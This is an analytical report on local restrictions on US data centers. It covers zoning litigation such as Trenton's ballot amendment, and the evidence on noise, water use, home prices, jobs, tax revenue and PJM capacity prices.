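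Prologis told the Ohio Supreme Court that it had spent $38 million by August, according to the Herald-Star (2026). When it sued the city in federal court on November 12, it put the figure at more than $42 million. If the company's figures are right, it had spent roughly nine-tenths of that total before the court ordered the vote. It is less clear how much it had spent before the petition, which could matter if the judge asks when Prologis should have expected the rules to change.

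The suit argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and can't apply to a project the city has already permitted. Lawyers for residents had demanded on November 9 that the city revoke the zoning certificate. But in July, one of the petition's organizers had said that the amendment would not stop the data center under construction but could prevent others, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026).

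Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that construction was continuing on November 16. On November 19, residents asked to join the case. They argue that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal," according to Nissley (2026) in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*. The city has said it will defend against the suit, but its council tried to keep the amendment off the ballot. If the judge keeps the residents out, the city will be the amendment's only defender.

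### When filing first is enough

In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, developers submitted plans for a data center on a nearly seven-acre industrial site before the city adopted new data center rules in October 2026. The planning commission approved the plans 5–0 on November 12 over residents' objections. Its chairman said the commission had to judge the application under the old ordinance, Giella reports. The developers didn't need to show that they had spent money on the project for the old rules to apply. They say they are trying to meet as many of the new requirements as possible. They still need state approvals for sewer and stormwater plans before the city can issue building permits.

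Where the filing date decides which rules apply, developers have a reason to file as soon as a council announces stricter rules. This may explain the timing of the eight proposals in Upper Merion Township, also in Pennsylvania.

Ohio developers are making the same argument. One, K-Nova, says a village must judge its project by the rules in force on April 1, 2026, because it applied weeks before the village considered a moratorium, Scioto Post reports. In Urbana, Ohio, Thor Equities submitted a site plan in February 2026. The council passed a 12-month pause in March and later removed data centers from the permitted uses in its manufacturing district, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). Thor has sued. It has a good case if filing is enough, but a much weaker one if it also needs the kind of permits and construction spending that Prologis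 has.

### How often restrictions stop construction

These disputes show how a restriction can fail. Miklian tried to measure how often this happens nationally by matching 2,191 data center projects from four public sources to the 603 local restrictions adopted since January 2017.

Miklian found no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties with a restriction. Another 147 had a project on record by the time of their first restriction, nine got one only later, and the order was unclear in 33. Counties with a recorded project were nearly three times as likely to adopt a restriction (27% against 10%), but counties without one are so much more numerous that they account for most of the restrictions. Most counties with a restriction were therefore preparing for data centers in general or reacting to news from elsewhere, unless developers were already looking there in secret. Some restrictions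 may have kept developers away, but an inventory of announced projects can't show this because it omits projects that were never proposed.

Counties were more likely to adopt their first data center restriction soon after a project there became public. In the first six months from the announcement, the monthly chance of adoption was 1.76 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, a big increase given that the chance across all the counties and months studied was only about 0.1%. In the following six months, the increase was 0.38 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

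Miklian used the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month to see whether early restrictions stopped construction. The table compares projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with all the others. The adjusted figures compare projects announced in the same month and account for their reported size.

| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
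|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.89 points lower |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded beforehand | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.35 points lower |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded beforehand | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.16 points lower |

Most of the raw gap between 16% and 47% probably reflects timing. Of the 110 projects under early restrictions, 86 were announced in 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. Adjusting for the month of announcement and for size removes about three-quarters of the gap. The remaining gap is 7.89 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in construction or no reduction.

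A better test would give every project the same amount of time to start, but only 15 of the projects under early restrictions have a full year of follow-up so far, too few to conclude much. It is also unclear how many of the 18 projects that started did so despite a restriction. Two began before the restriction, one began after it, and Miklian has no start month for the other 15.

The study may also understate the effect of a binding restriction, because it counts a project as restricted if any local government in the same county acted, even though a city's moratorium doesn't apply in the township next door. It also counts the Nebius project in Independence as restricted, although the city exempted it by name. Leaving it out raises the estimated gap to 8.76 points, with an interval that still includes zero. But some projects may have had financing or grid problems before any council acted,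 which would make restrictions look more effective than they are. The data on restrictions are also uneven, and their compilers flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking.

### Prior opposition and cancellations

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand. The estimates suggest that they worked better where residents had not, by 18.81 points (interval 6.67 to 31.12). One explanation in the paper is that a permit application gives residents a specific project to organize against, but a moratorium that covers only new applications doesn't apply to that project. Birmingham fits this explanation, since its two pending projects could continue.

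This result does not show that protest backfires, because it depends heavily on a group of 39 projects, of which one had started. "No opposition recorded" means that four databases contained none, and they may miss protests in places with little local news. Projects that are moving ahead quickly also probably attract more opposition.

Cancellations are similarly hard to interpret. Developers had cancelled 95 of the 898 projects, including 24 of the 110 under early restrictions (22%) and 71 of the other 788 (9%). But 10 of those 24 cancellations came before the restriction, six came in the same month, and only eight clearly came afterward. A restriction already in force can therefore explain at most 14 of them, though the prospect of one may have contributed to others.

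Miklian makes stronger claims in the paper's abstract and introduction than these estimates support. One is that restrictions adopted in the first six months halt construction more effectively than later ones. The main comparison doesn't test this, because it sets projects under early restrictions against all others, most of them in places with no restriction. The abstract also describes a "strong" spillover between neighboring counties. For neighbors that share an opposition group, the estimated increase in monthly adoption is 5.76 points, with an interval from −1.22 to 12.73, and Miklian later calls that test inconclusive. Counties with and without local news coverage of a project adopted restrictions at almost the same rate afterward (11 of 82 compared with 10 of 82).

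### What a local veto can and cannot stop

Local governments can block a data center most easily before a developer files an application, as in Boise. After that, a council can still refuse to rezone the land, because a developer normally has no right to a rezoning. Once the zoning code allows the data center, filing an application may be enough in some states to protect the project from a later ban. After the city has issued permits and the developer has spent heavily, a new ban may lead mainly to a lawsuit, unless opponents can show that the approvals were unlawful, as residents argued in Wilmington.

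The veto is also limited to land within the local boundary. Trenton was planning to annex 600 acres for another Amazon data center, WYSU reported in August. If the city annexes the land, the charter amendment could stop a project of more than 25 MW there, even if Prologis wins its case. Otherwise, the decision will rest with whichever government controls zoning outside the city. A developer that loses can also try another county, and a state can take the decision away from local officials.

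Timing matters even more for voters than for councils because petitions take time. Trenton residents learned of the project in fall 2025 and questioned it at a council meeting that November. The city issued the zoning certificate on December 16. In Ohio, a vote on a charter amendment must come at least 60 days after the ordinance that calls it. Even if residents had filed a valid petition on the night of the meeting and the council had acted on it immediately, they could not have voted before the city issued the certificate. Only the council could have acted in time, for example by adopting a moratorium, but the city had just sold Prologis the land.

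## Measured effects on the people who live nearby

Councils and voters usually decide on a data center before it opens, so they must rely on forecasts of its effects. Existing data centers offer some evidence. Economists have studied home prices and jobs in detail, but their results conflict. There are many more complaints and calculations about noise and generator exhaust than measurements of them at people's homes.

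### Noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from its cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night. Backup generators add noise during power cuts and routine tests, and a campus that makes its own electricity from gas may run turbines all year.

Inspectors measure sound in decibels, usually at the property line. Outdoors, the level from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 90 decibels at 50 feet becomes about 66 at 800 feet. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly. Ten identical machines are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud. The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low frequencies, so a site can meet its legal limit while neighbors still hear a hum indoors.

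Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 200 operating data centers, according to *POWERLESS* (2026), a student thesis. UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS* mentions complaints there of whirring at up to 90 decibels, about as loud as a subway train. That figure is hard to interpret without a distance, since it could describe the sound beside a generator or in a bedroom. Virginia's legislative auditors found persistent noise problems at some sites near homes, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026).

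Neighbors of Vantage VA2, a data center in Loudoun County, have complained about the building, which the county had to allow by right. D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* reports that the county board voted 7–2 on March 18, 2025, to end by-right approval for data centers. Some pending projects can still go ahead under the old rules, but they lose that right if their plans change substantially.

A county can write a noise limit fairly easily. The limit needs to set a maximum level at the nearest home, by day and by night, that covers low frequencies and applies during generator tests. Builders can meet it with slower fans, enclosures, walls or more distance from homes. These measures are much cheaper to plan at the start than to add later.

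### Exhaust from generators and turbines

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which irritate the lungs and contribute to heart and lung disease. Regulators usually calculate this pollution instead of measuring it at neighboring homes. They multiply an engine's power by its running hours and by the pollution it emits per kilowatt-hour, then model how the wind spreads the exhaust.

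The biggest difference between backup and main power is how many hours each runs. Suppose a backup generator runs for 20 hours a year and a gas turbine of the same size runs for all 8,760. The turbine would have to be 438 times cleaner per kilowatt-hour to emit no more than the generator over the year. A town that accepts a data center with backup generators is therefore accepting far less pollution than it would from a campus that runs on its own turbines.

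Annual emissions totals can hide short peaks. If an operator tests dozens of diesel generators on one windless morning, the nearest homes may get much of the year's exhaust in a few hours. Testing the generators on different days, fitting filters and catalysts, and building taller stacks all help reduce these peaks.

In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) estimates the damage from data centers' air pollution and greenhouse gases at about $25 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Texas and Virginia account for 30% of the damage. The total includes climate damage and pollution from distant power plants, so it doesn't measure what people breathe next to a data center. Air monitors installed at the nearest homes before construction starts would measure that much better.

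### Local water supply

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, in amounts that depend mainly on the cooling system. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) collects ranges for those amounts, which the table applies to a data center whose computers draw 100 MW around the clock. The table also uses the paper's figure of 300 gallons a day per household.

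| Cooling system | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons on an average day | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative tower | 1.99–4.00 | 1.3–2.5 million | 4,200–8,500 |
| Outside air, with some evaporation | 0.50–1.80 | 320,000–1.1 million | 1,100–3,800 |
| Hybrid | 0.30–1.50 | 190,000–950,000 | 600–3,200 |
| Dry | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Akinade and colleagues report that evaporative cooling needs 25–35% less cooling power during summer peaks. Dry systems also have to move a lot of air, so a town that insists on one should check how it will affect noise levels.

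A data center can use a lot of water even if its developer promises "closed-loop" cooling. The loop carries heat away from the chips, but the building still has to release that heat outdoors, which can require water. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has a closed loop and will need 8 million gallons of water a day when complete.

Yearly totals are misleading too, because a water utility has to meet demand on the hottest day. A Microsoft data center in Wisconsin uses about 23,000 gallons on an average day but asked for up to 700,000, which is 30 times as much. Typical customers' peaks are only 1.5 to 2.5 times their average. Akinade and colleagues therefore compare a data center's peak with its utility's capacity:

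share of capacity = (average daily use ÷ utility's maximum daily supply) × fraction evaporated × (peak-day use ÷ average-day use)

For Lebanon, this gives (1.27 ÷ 4.6 million gallons) × 0.77 × 6.3, or 134%. A Google data center in Henderson, Nevada, is at the other extreme, at 0.2%, because the regional water system is so large. Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, but their combined peak of about 15 million gallons a day is only 1.9% of what the region's three big utilities can deliver.

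The 134% figure for Lebanon compares the finished campus with today's waterworks. The campus will need 8 million gallons (an average of 1.27 million times 6.3), which the city can't fully supply until 2031. The figure shows how much the city has to build and does not mean that residents have run short. It also counts only the water that evaporates, although the pipes have to carry all of it. Counting all of it would raise the figure to 174%. For six of the ten sites in the study, the ratio of peak to average use is an assumption.

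Expanding the waterworks can be expensive for a small town. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to an upgrade costing more than $100 million. Leesburg, Virginia, had a developer pay for a $25 million upgrade. In Newton County, Georgia, customers are absorbing the cost of upgrades, and water rates there are due to rise 33% over two years. The effect on residents therefore depends heavily on who pays for the new pipes, as well as on the cooling system. (Rivers and aquifers shared with other places raise separate problems.)

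### Home prices near data centers

A data center can lower the price of nearby homes because fewer people want to live near it. In a survey by Redfin, a real estate company, 53% of US residents opposed building an AI data center in their neighborhood and 34% supported it. But a data center can also raise prices across a county if it brings jobs or pays for better schools. Studies have found both effects, partly because they cover different areas.

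Terry Clower and Keith Waters of George Mason University studied 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia and found that homes closer to data centers tended to sell for more, according to the Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center*. After adjusting for other influences, such as industrial sites and Dulles airport, they found no statistical evidence that proximity lowered values, according to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*.

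This kind of comparison can easily mislead because developers prefer sites with good roads, reliable utilities and jobs nearby, which home buyers also like. Suppose a house near a data center sells for $700,000 and a similar one ten miles away sells for $600,000. If the nearer house would have sold for $740,000 without the data center, its owner has lost $40,000, but the comparison shows a $100,000 premium. Researchers can adjust only for the advantages they have data on. The comparison can also make a data center's effect look worse than it is, since many of these data centers are under flight paths or along highways, where homes were already cheaper. Waters adds that Northern Virginia has a severe housing shortage, so buyers there may be less choosy than elsewhere.

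Following prices over time avoids much of this problem. Schlauch and Greenhill (2026), in *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values*, compared home sales near newly announced large data centers with sales in similar areas where companies announced data centers later. Both groups eventually attracted a developer, so they should be more alike than areas chosen by distance alone. Over the five years after an announcement, prices within three miles were 3% lower on average than they would otherwise have been. Within one mile they were 7.2% lower, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 home. The losses were larger near hyperscale data centers, in urban areas and near an area's first large data center. Nationwide, the losses total $20.6 billion.

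Two other studies broadly agree that the effect on home prices depends on a data center's size. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton thesis on Virginia and Texas, compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after completion. The overall effect on prices was close to zero. Small data centers, mostly colocation, had no detectable effect, while mid-size and large ones lowered prices by about 1.3–1.8%. Rents near the larger ones also fell, which suggests that people found those places less pleasant to live in, because rents should have fallen less if only investors' expectations had changed. The Close describes a nationwide study that estimated a 6.8% fall in prices near newly opened hyperscale data centers, fading out beyond about 14 kilometers, and little effect near other large data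 centers.

Timing could explain some of the gap between the 1.3–1.8% and 7.2% estimates. Schlauch and Greenhill find that before 2021, prices fell mainly when a data center began operating. For more recent projects, nearly all of the fall came at the announcement. A study of these projects whose baseline is the price just before the building is finished will miss most of the loss. Liu's comparison group, homes 5 to 10 miles away, may also be too close. If the effect near hyperscale data centers extends 14 kilometers (almost nine miles), some of those homes lost value too, and the estimated difference will be too small.

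The same timing problem may affect an analysis by Realtor.com, a property listings company. It found a 1% rise in sale prices in the year after a large data center was built, which disappeared by the second year, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*

The developer Sabey Data Centers paid for a study in Indiana while seeking approval for a 250 MW campus. It found that homes within 1.5 miles of four data centers gained 42% in value from 2021 to 2026, compared with 41% in the surrounding markets. But when Bisnow looked at each county separately, it found that nearby homes had done better in only one, where they gained 49% against 32%. In the other three, they lagged by 1, 6 and 9 percentage points.

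Very small samples are even less informative. FXBG Advance's *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers* cites an 18% rise in one year in a Virginia subdivision near data centers, but only seven homes had sold there in the year before. A master's thesis by van Tilburg found that prices near data centers in the Netherlands rose by 5.27% after development, so losses are not inevitable. But results from another country's planning system may not apply to a Virginia suburb.

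Studies of whole counties mostly find higher prices. In their latest results, reported by Brookings, Bahar and Wright find a rise of 2–5%. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds sustained increases.

| Study | Area | What it compares | Effect on home prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason, in Schar School | Northern Virginia | Homes at different distances, in one year | Higher nearer data centers |
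| Schlauch and Greenhill | US, within 3 miles | Areas near earlier and later announcements | Down 7.2% within 1 mile, 3% within 3 miles |
| Hyperscale study, in The Close | US, up to about 9 miles | Prices near hyperscale openings | Down 6.8% |
| Liu | Virginia and Texas, within 1.5 miles | Near and farther homes, before and after completion | About zero overall; down 1.3–1.8% near larger ones |
| Realtor.com, in Atlanta Agent Magazine | US neighborhoods | Similar neighborhoods with and without a new data center | Up 1% in the first year, then no difference |
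| Brookings | US counties or labor markets | Places with built and canceled projects | Up 2–5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues | US counties | Counties more and less suited to data centers by old geography | Up |

The national results for nearby homes and for counties can both be right. In a hypothetical county with 100,000 homes worth $400,000 each, suppose the 2,000 homes within a mile of a new data center lose 7.2% of their value and the other 98,000 gain 3%. The county average would rise by 2.8%. It would not show the $28,800 loss on each nearby home, because those homes are only 2% of the total.

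Simple comparisons between counties are even weaker evidence. The median home value is $431,750 in counties with ten or more data centers and $174,500 in counties with none, according to the National Association of Realtors. CoStar's *Commercial properties gain traction near data centers study finds* reports that prices rose by 95% in the first group and 64% in the second from 2014 to 2024. But many of the counties with data centers are big metropolitan areas that were already richer. The association's researcher, Nadia Evangelou, told Inman (2026) that the numbers don't mean a new data center will raise the value of nearby homes.

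Higher county home prices help owners who sell but make homes less affordable for renters and first-time buyers. Half the agents in the association's survey reported higher commercial property values near data centers, so owners of industrial land may do especially well.

The most credible estimate so far is that a large new data center lowers the value of homes within a mile by several percent. A small colocation building in an existing business park probably has close to no effect on the value of nearby homes.

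### Jobs and wages

Data centers employ few people for what they cost. Bahar and Wright estimate that a typical hyperscale campus costs $500 million to $2 billion to build and employs 50 to 200 operations staff. Construction needs many more workers, but only temporarily. Local suppliers, such as fiber contractors, may also hire.

To estimate how many jobs a data center creates, researchers need to know how many jobs the county would have gained without it, which is hard because counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others. Bahar and Wright's latest study compares places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one but canceled it. Both kinds of places had passed a developer's checks on land, power and fiber. The data cover about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects.

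Brookings reports that after a county's first large data center opened, data processing employment rose by 56% over ten years and telecommunications employment rose by 43%. In a typical county, that comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs. The percentages are large because these industries employed few people to begin with. If 200 people worked in data processing, a 56% increase would add 112 jobs. Telecommunications employment grew in counties with hyperscale data centers but not in those with colocation centers. Wages did not change.

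An earlier draft, from May 2026, had much more favorable results. In it, Bahar and Wright compared each county that had received a data center with a mix of counties that had not, weighted to match its earlier employment. They estimated that total private employment rose by 4–5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, including about 500 in the information sector, and that wages rose by about 3%. The two versions don't measure exactly the same thing, and the new one includes more data centers, but the choice of comparison clearly matters a lot. A council that still relies on the May figures will expect far too much.

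The newer comparison has weaknesses too. Some of the reasons companies cancel projects, such as a power shortage or a weak local economy, could also hold back other employers, which would make data centers look better than they are. The sample of 52 cancellations is also small. The May draft dated many openings by when a building first appeared on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. In a check of 11 Texas data centers, nine of those dates were within two years of the dates in state tax records, so the year-by-year results are approximate.

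Some of the 56% may be relabeling. In 2022, US statisticians widened the data-processing category to include data center operators explicitly. Any existing jobs that moved into it would look like new ones, mostly in counties that have data centers. The May draft avoided this problem by using the broader information sector.

Alvarez and colleagues try to avoid the problem of site choice by using old features of a county that make data centers more likely but should not otherwise affect its recent growth. One is terrain that made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build, and another is a point of access to the fiber network. They combine these with the growth of data centers outside the United States, which conditions in one American county could hardly have caused. This instrumental-variable design uses only the part of data center growth that these outside factors predict.

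They find gains in total employment, the number of business establishments, income and wages, with construction jobs rising most in the early years. Their measure did not predict county growth before the data center boom, which supports their method. But easy terrain and good connections could also have attracted warehouses or offices around the same time, and the method would attribute those jobs to data centers. An earlier version of the paper used a weaker measure, based partly on where urban college graduates lived in 1980, and places with many graduates did well after 1995 for many reasons. The data in that version also ended in 2020, before most of the very large AI campuses existed.

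The employment result also weakens when the comparison stays within each state. The estimate falls from 0.039 to 0.026 and is no longer statistically significant, according to Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, a summary of the paper. An estimate of 0.039 means that employment was about 3.9% higher when data center revenue was 2.7 times as large. The true effect could still be positive, but part of the original result may have arisen because states such as Texas were growing quickly anyway. A separate study of Texas counties, which Bahar and Wright cite, found no measurable effect on total employment.

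Even a correct count of new jobs doesn't show who gets them, since some may go to specialist technicians who move in or commute from another county. A town that wants jobs for its residents would do better to ask for training places and local hiring than to rely on a county-wide forecast.

### Local tax revenue

Tax revenue can be a much larger local benefit than jobs. A data center's owner pays property tax on the land and buildings and, in some states, on the equipment inside, which can be worth more than the buildings. The center has few employees, so it adds few children to local schools and little traffic once construction ends.

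In Loudoun County, a high-end case, data centers paid $733 million in property taxes in 2024, about a third of the county's property tax revenue. That is around $1,740 per resident, based on the 2020 census count of about 421,000. Redfin found that school spending in Loudoun and neighboring Prince William County had nearly doubled in a decade while homeowners' tax rates fell. Inflation and rising enrollment would have raised school spending somewhat anyway, but without the data centers the counties would have needed higher taxes or smaller budgets.

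The same figures show how dependent the county has become on data centers. If data centers pay $733 million out of about $2.2 billion, everyone else pays about $1.47 billion. If the county lost all the data center money, it would have to raise everyone else's property taxes by half to keep the same budget. A more plausible fall of 20% would cost the county $147 million and require a 10% rise.

Such a fall can happen without any data center closing, because computer equipment loses value quickly and the tax on it falls too. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4% of its assessed value, and the assessment drops from 50% of the purchase price in the first year to 10% in the fifth. Chips that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. The county keeps its revenue only if the owner keeps buying new chips, which depends on demand for computing and on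 whether another site offers cheaper power. A county can protect itself by spending the money on one-time projects or saving part of it, instead of relying on it to pay permanent staff.

Few other places should expect as much revenue as Loudoun, which has about 200 data centers. Each brings in less than $4 million on average, though a new AI campus may pay far more. State law and the local deal matter just as much. Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment, so Trenton can't collect property tax on the chips in its new data center, and the abatement it granted reduces the tax on the buildings.

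## Costs and benefits that cross the local boundary

Loudoun County keeps the taxes its data centers pay, but they draw power from a grid that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. The people who vote on a data center, the people it harms and the people who benefit from it are rarely the same. This is a problem whether local communities or the market chooses the site. County officials answer only to county voters, even when most of the people affected live elsewhere. Developers respond to prices, but many effects on outsiders have no price or are charged to someone else.

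| Effect | Area it reaches | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nearby homes, sometimes across a town line | Host city or county |
| Property tax revenue | Host county, city and school district | Host government and state |
| Price of reserving power plants | The whole grid region | Grid operator and federal regulator |
| Spending on local power lines | One utility's territory | State utility commission |
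| Water use | The water utility's customers and people downstream | Water utility and state |
| Air pollution | Places downwind, sometimes in other states | State and federal agencies |
| Computing | Users anywhere | The companies and their customers |

### How data centers raise power prices across a region

PJM Interconnection runs the largest US power grid, which serves about 65 million people. It pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a safety reserve and buys the total, called capacity, at an auction normally held about three years ahead. Every plant PJM accepts gets the same price per megawatt, unless power lines are too congested for areas to share supply. When few spare plants are available, a modest rise in forecast demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

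In the auction for the year starting in June 2025, PJM bought 8% less capacity than the year before, but the price in most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reran the auction without data centers to estimate how much they added to the cost. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2025) puts the amount at $9.33 billion, or 63% of the total. Brookings describes this share as nearly two-thirds "of the increase", but the monitor was comparing the auction with the rerun, not with the previous year's auction. Without data centers, the auction would still have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice as much as the year before.

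Other changes also raised the price. PJM had adopted a stricter method for judging how much each plant can be relied on, and the monitor estimated that this added about $4.4 billion to the same auction, Utility Dive reports. DC Office of the People's Counsel (2025), the consumer advocate for Washington, D.C., also points to plants that PJM kept running under special contracts but left out of the auction. Adding these estimates together may count the same billions more than once, because in a tight market removing any one cause could lower the price a lot.

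The monitor has since repeated the calculation for three more auctions. The latest results are in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Amount due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
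| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The percentages fell even though data center demand in PJM's forecast rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW between the first and last of these four auctions. After a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, PJM capped the price from the 2026 delivery year onward. Without the cap, the auction for 2027 would have cost $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it and leads to a shortage instead. In the latest auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target, leaving a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM says this raises the risk of outages but doesn't mean it will necessarily run out of power.

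High prices have so far attracted little new supply. The latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. One reason may be that the auction fixes a plant's price for only one year, while the plant takes decades to pay off. PJM said in May 2026 that its current capacity market can't secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

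Because PJM buys capacity years ahead, customers also pay for data centers that don't exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the auction for 2027, about $6.2 billion was for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reports. Demand forecasts can also change quickly. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to cover its shortage, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The monitor and state consumer advocates have asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

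*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts more of the blame on PJM. It rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both this and the monitor's account could be right, because a grid operator that overestimates its needs makes each new data center more expensive for everyone.

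### From the auction to a household bill

Capacity is only part of the cost of power. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The monitor attributes $11.11 of the 2026 price to data centers' effect on capacity. A household using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $117 a year for that effect if its supplier passes on the average cost. The amount varies because, as PJM points out, some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices.

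The $11.11 leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of electricity itself or on spending on power lines. Between 2024 and 2025, PJM's average electricity price rose by half, but 58.5% of the increase came from fuel and similar running costs, so data centers shouldn't be blamed for most of it.

Power lines reach bills by a different route. A state commission decides how much a utility may collect from its customers each year. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, give the basic formula:

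allowed revenue = (value of the utility's plants and lines × approved rate of return) + operating costs and taxes

The commission then divides this total among households, businesses and industry, often partly by how much power each group uses at peak times. Suppose new lines for one data center cost $100 million a year and the data center accounts for 15% of peak demand. If the commission divides the cost by peak demand, the data center pays $15 million and everyone else pays $85 million for lines they didn't need. If it charges the data center directly, everyone else pays nothing. The project's cost to its neighbors therefore depends on a decision that the local zoning board has no part in.

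### When a large customer lowers bills

A new customer can also make power cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending is on plants and lines that cost about the same however much power flows through them, so more sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and a proposed data center would buy another 2 billion.

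| What happens | Utility's yearly cost | Average price per kilowatt-hour | Change for a typical household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10.0 cents | – |
| It adds $100 million in costs | $1.1 billion | 9.2 cents | $88 less a year |
| It adds $300 million in costs | $1.3 billion | 10.8 cents | $88 more a year |
| The utility spends $200 million a year on plants and lines, but the data center never opens | $1.2 billion | 12.0 cents | $210 more a year |

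The average price falls if each new kilowatt-hour costs less to supply than the existing average, which here means added costs below $200 million. But a data center often pays less than the average price. At 6 cents, it would bring in $120 million. Other customers would gain $20 million in the second row and lose $180 million in the third. What matters to them is whether the data center pays at least as much as it costs to serve. (Contracts with a minimum bill can reduce the loss in the last row.)

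Studies of the years up to 2024 mostly find that growth in electricity demand lowered prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most from 2019 to 2024, according to the American Public Power Association. That could be because data centers chose states with cheap power. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to rule this out with the same kind of instrumental-variable design that Alvarez and colleagues used for jobs. Their outside factor is the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, because companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the highways. They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5%, and they found no sign that utilities had shifted costs onto households.

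This estimate, too, may partly reflect warehouses and factories, which highways also attract. The study comes from EPRI, a research organization funded largely by utilities. Its main limit is that it ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so the two sets of findings cover different periods and don't contradict each other. Until 2024, data centers mostly joined grids with spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that the benefit may weaken or reverse if new plants become scarce and expensive, or if the expected demand doesn't come. Citing PJM, the Berkeley researchers also cautioned that "the past may not be a prelude" in *Retail Electricity Prices* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, March 2026).

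Using county data, Alvarez and colleagues also find that data centers raised local electricity prices, but only some years after they arrived.

Elsewhere, other costs matter more. Average household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose review was supported by Google's charitable arm, attribute the rise to a mix of causes that differs by region. In California, wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. Residents of PJM's region have good reason to worry about capacity costs, but a new data center may benefit residents of a state with spare power plants if the state commission makes it pay the full cost of its service.

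### Why refusing a data center doesn't protect a town's bills

In PJM's latest capacity auction, every part of the region paid the same price, $325 per megawatt-day. If a town in New Jersey refuses a 500 MW data center and the developer builds it in Ohio, PJM's demand forecast stays the same, and so does the price the New Jersey town pays for capacity. The town avoids the noise and gives up the tax revenue, but its residents still pay for the extra demand.

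Even if the developer abandoned the project entirely, bills might not change. The latest auction would still have been more than 6,300 MW short, so the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap, though the region would have had slightly more reserve power. Many refusals together could lower the price, but no single town can count on that. Each town therefore has a reason to accept a data center for the tax revenue and hope that others refuse.

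Refusing a data center can do more to limit what local customers pay for power lines if the project moves into another utility's territory. If the developer moves only a few miles, the same utility's customers will probably still pay.

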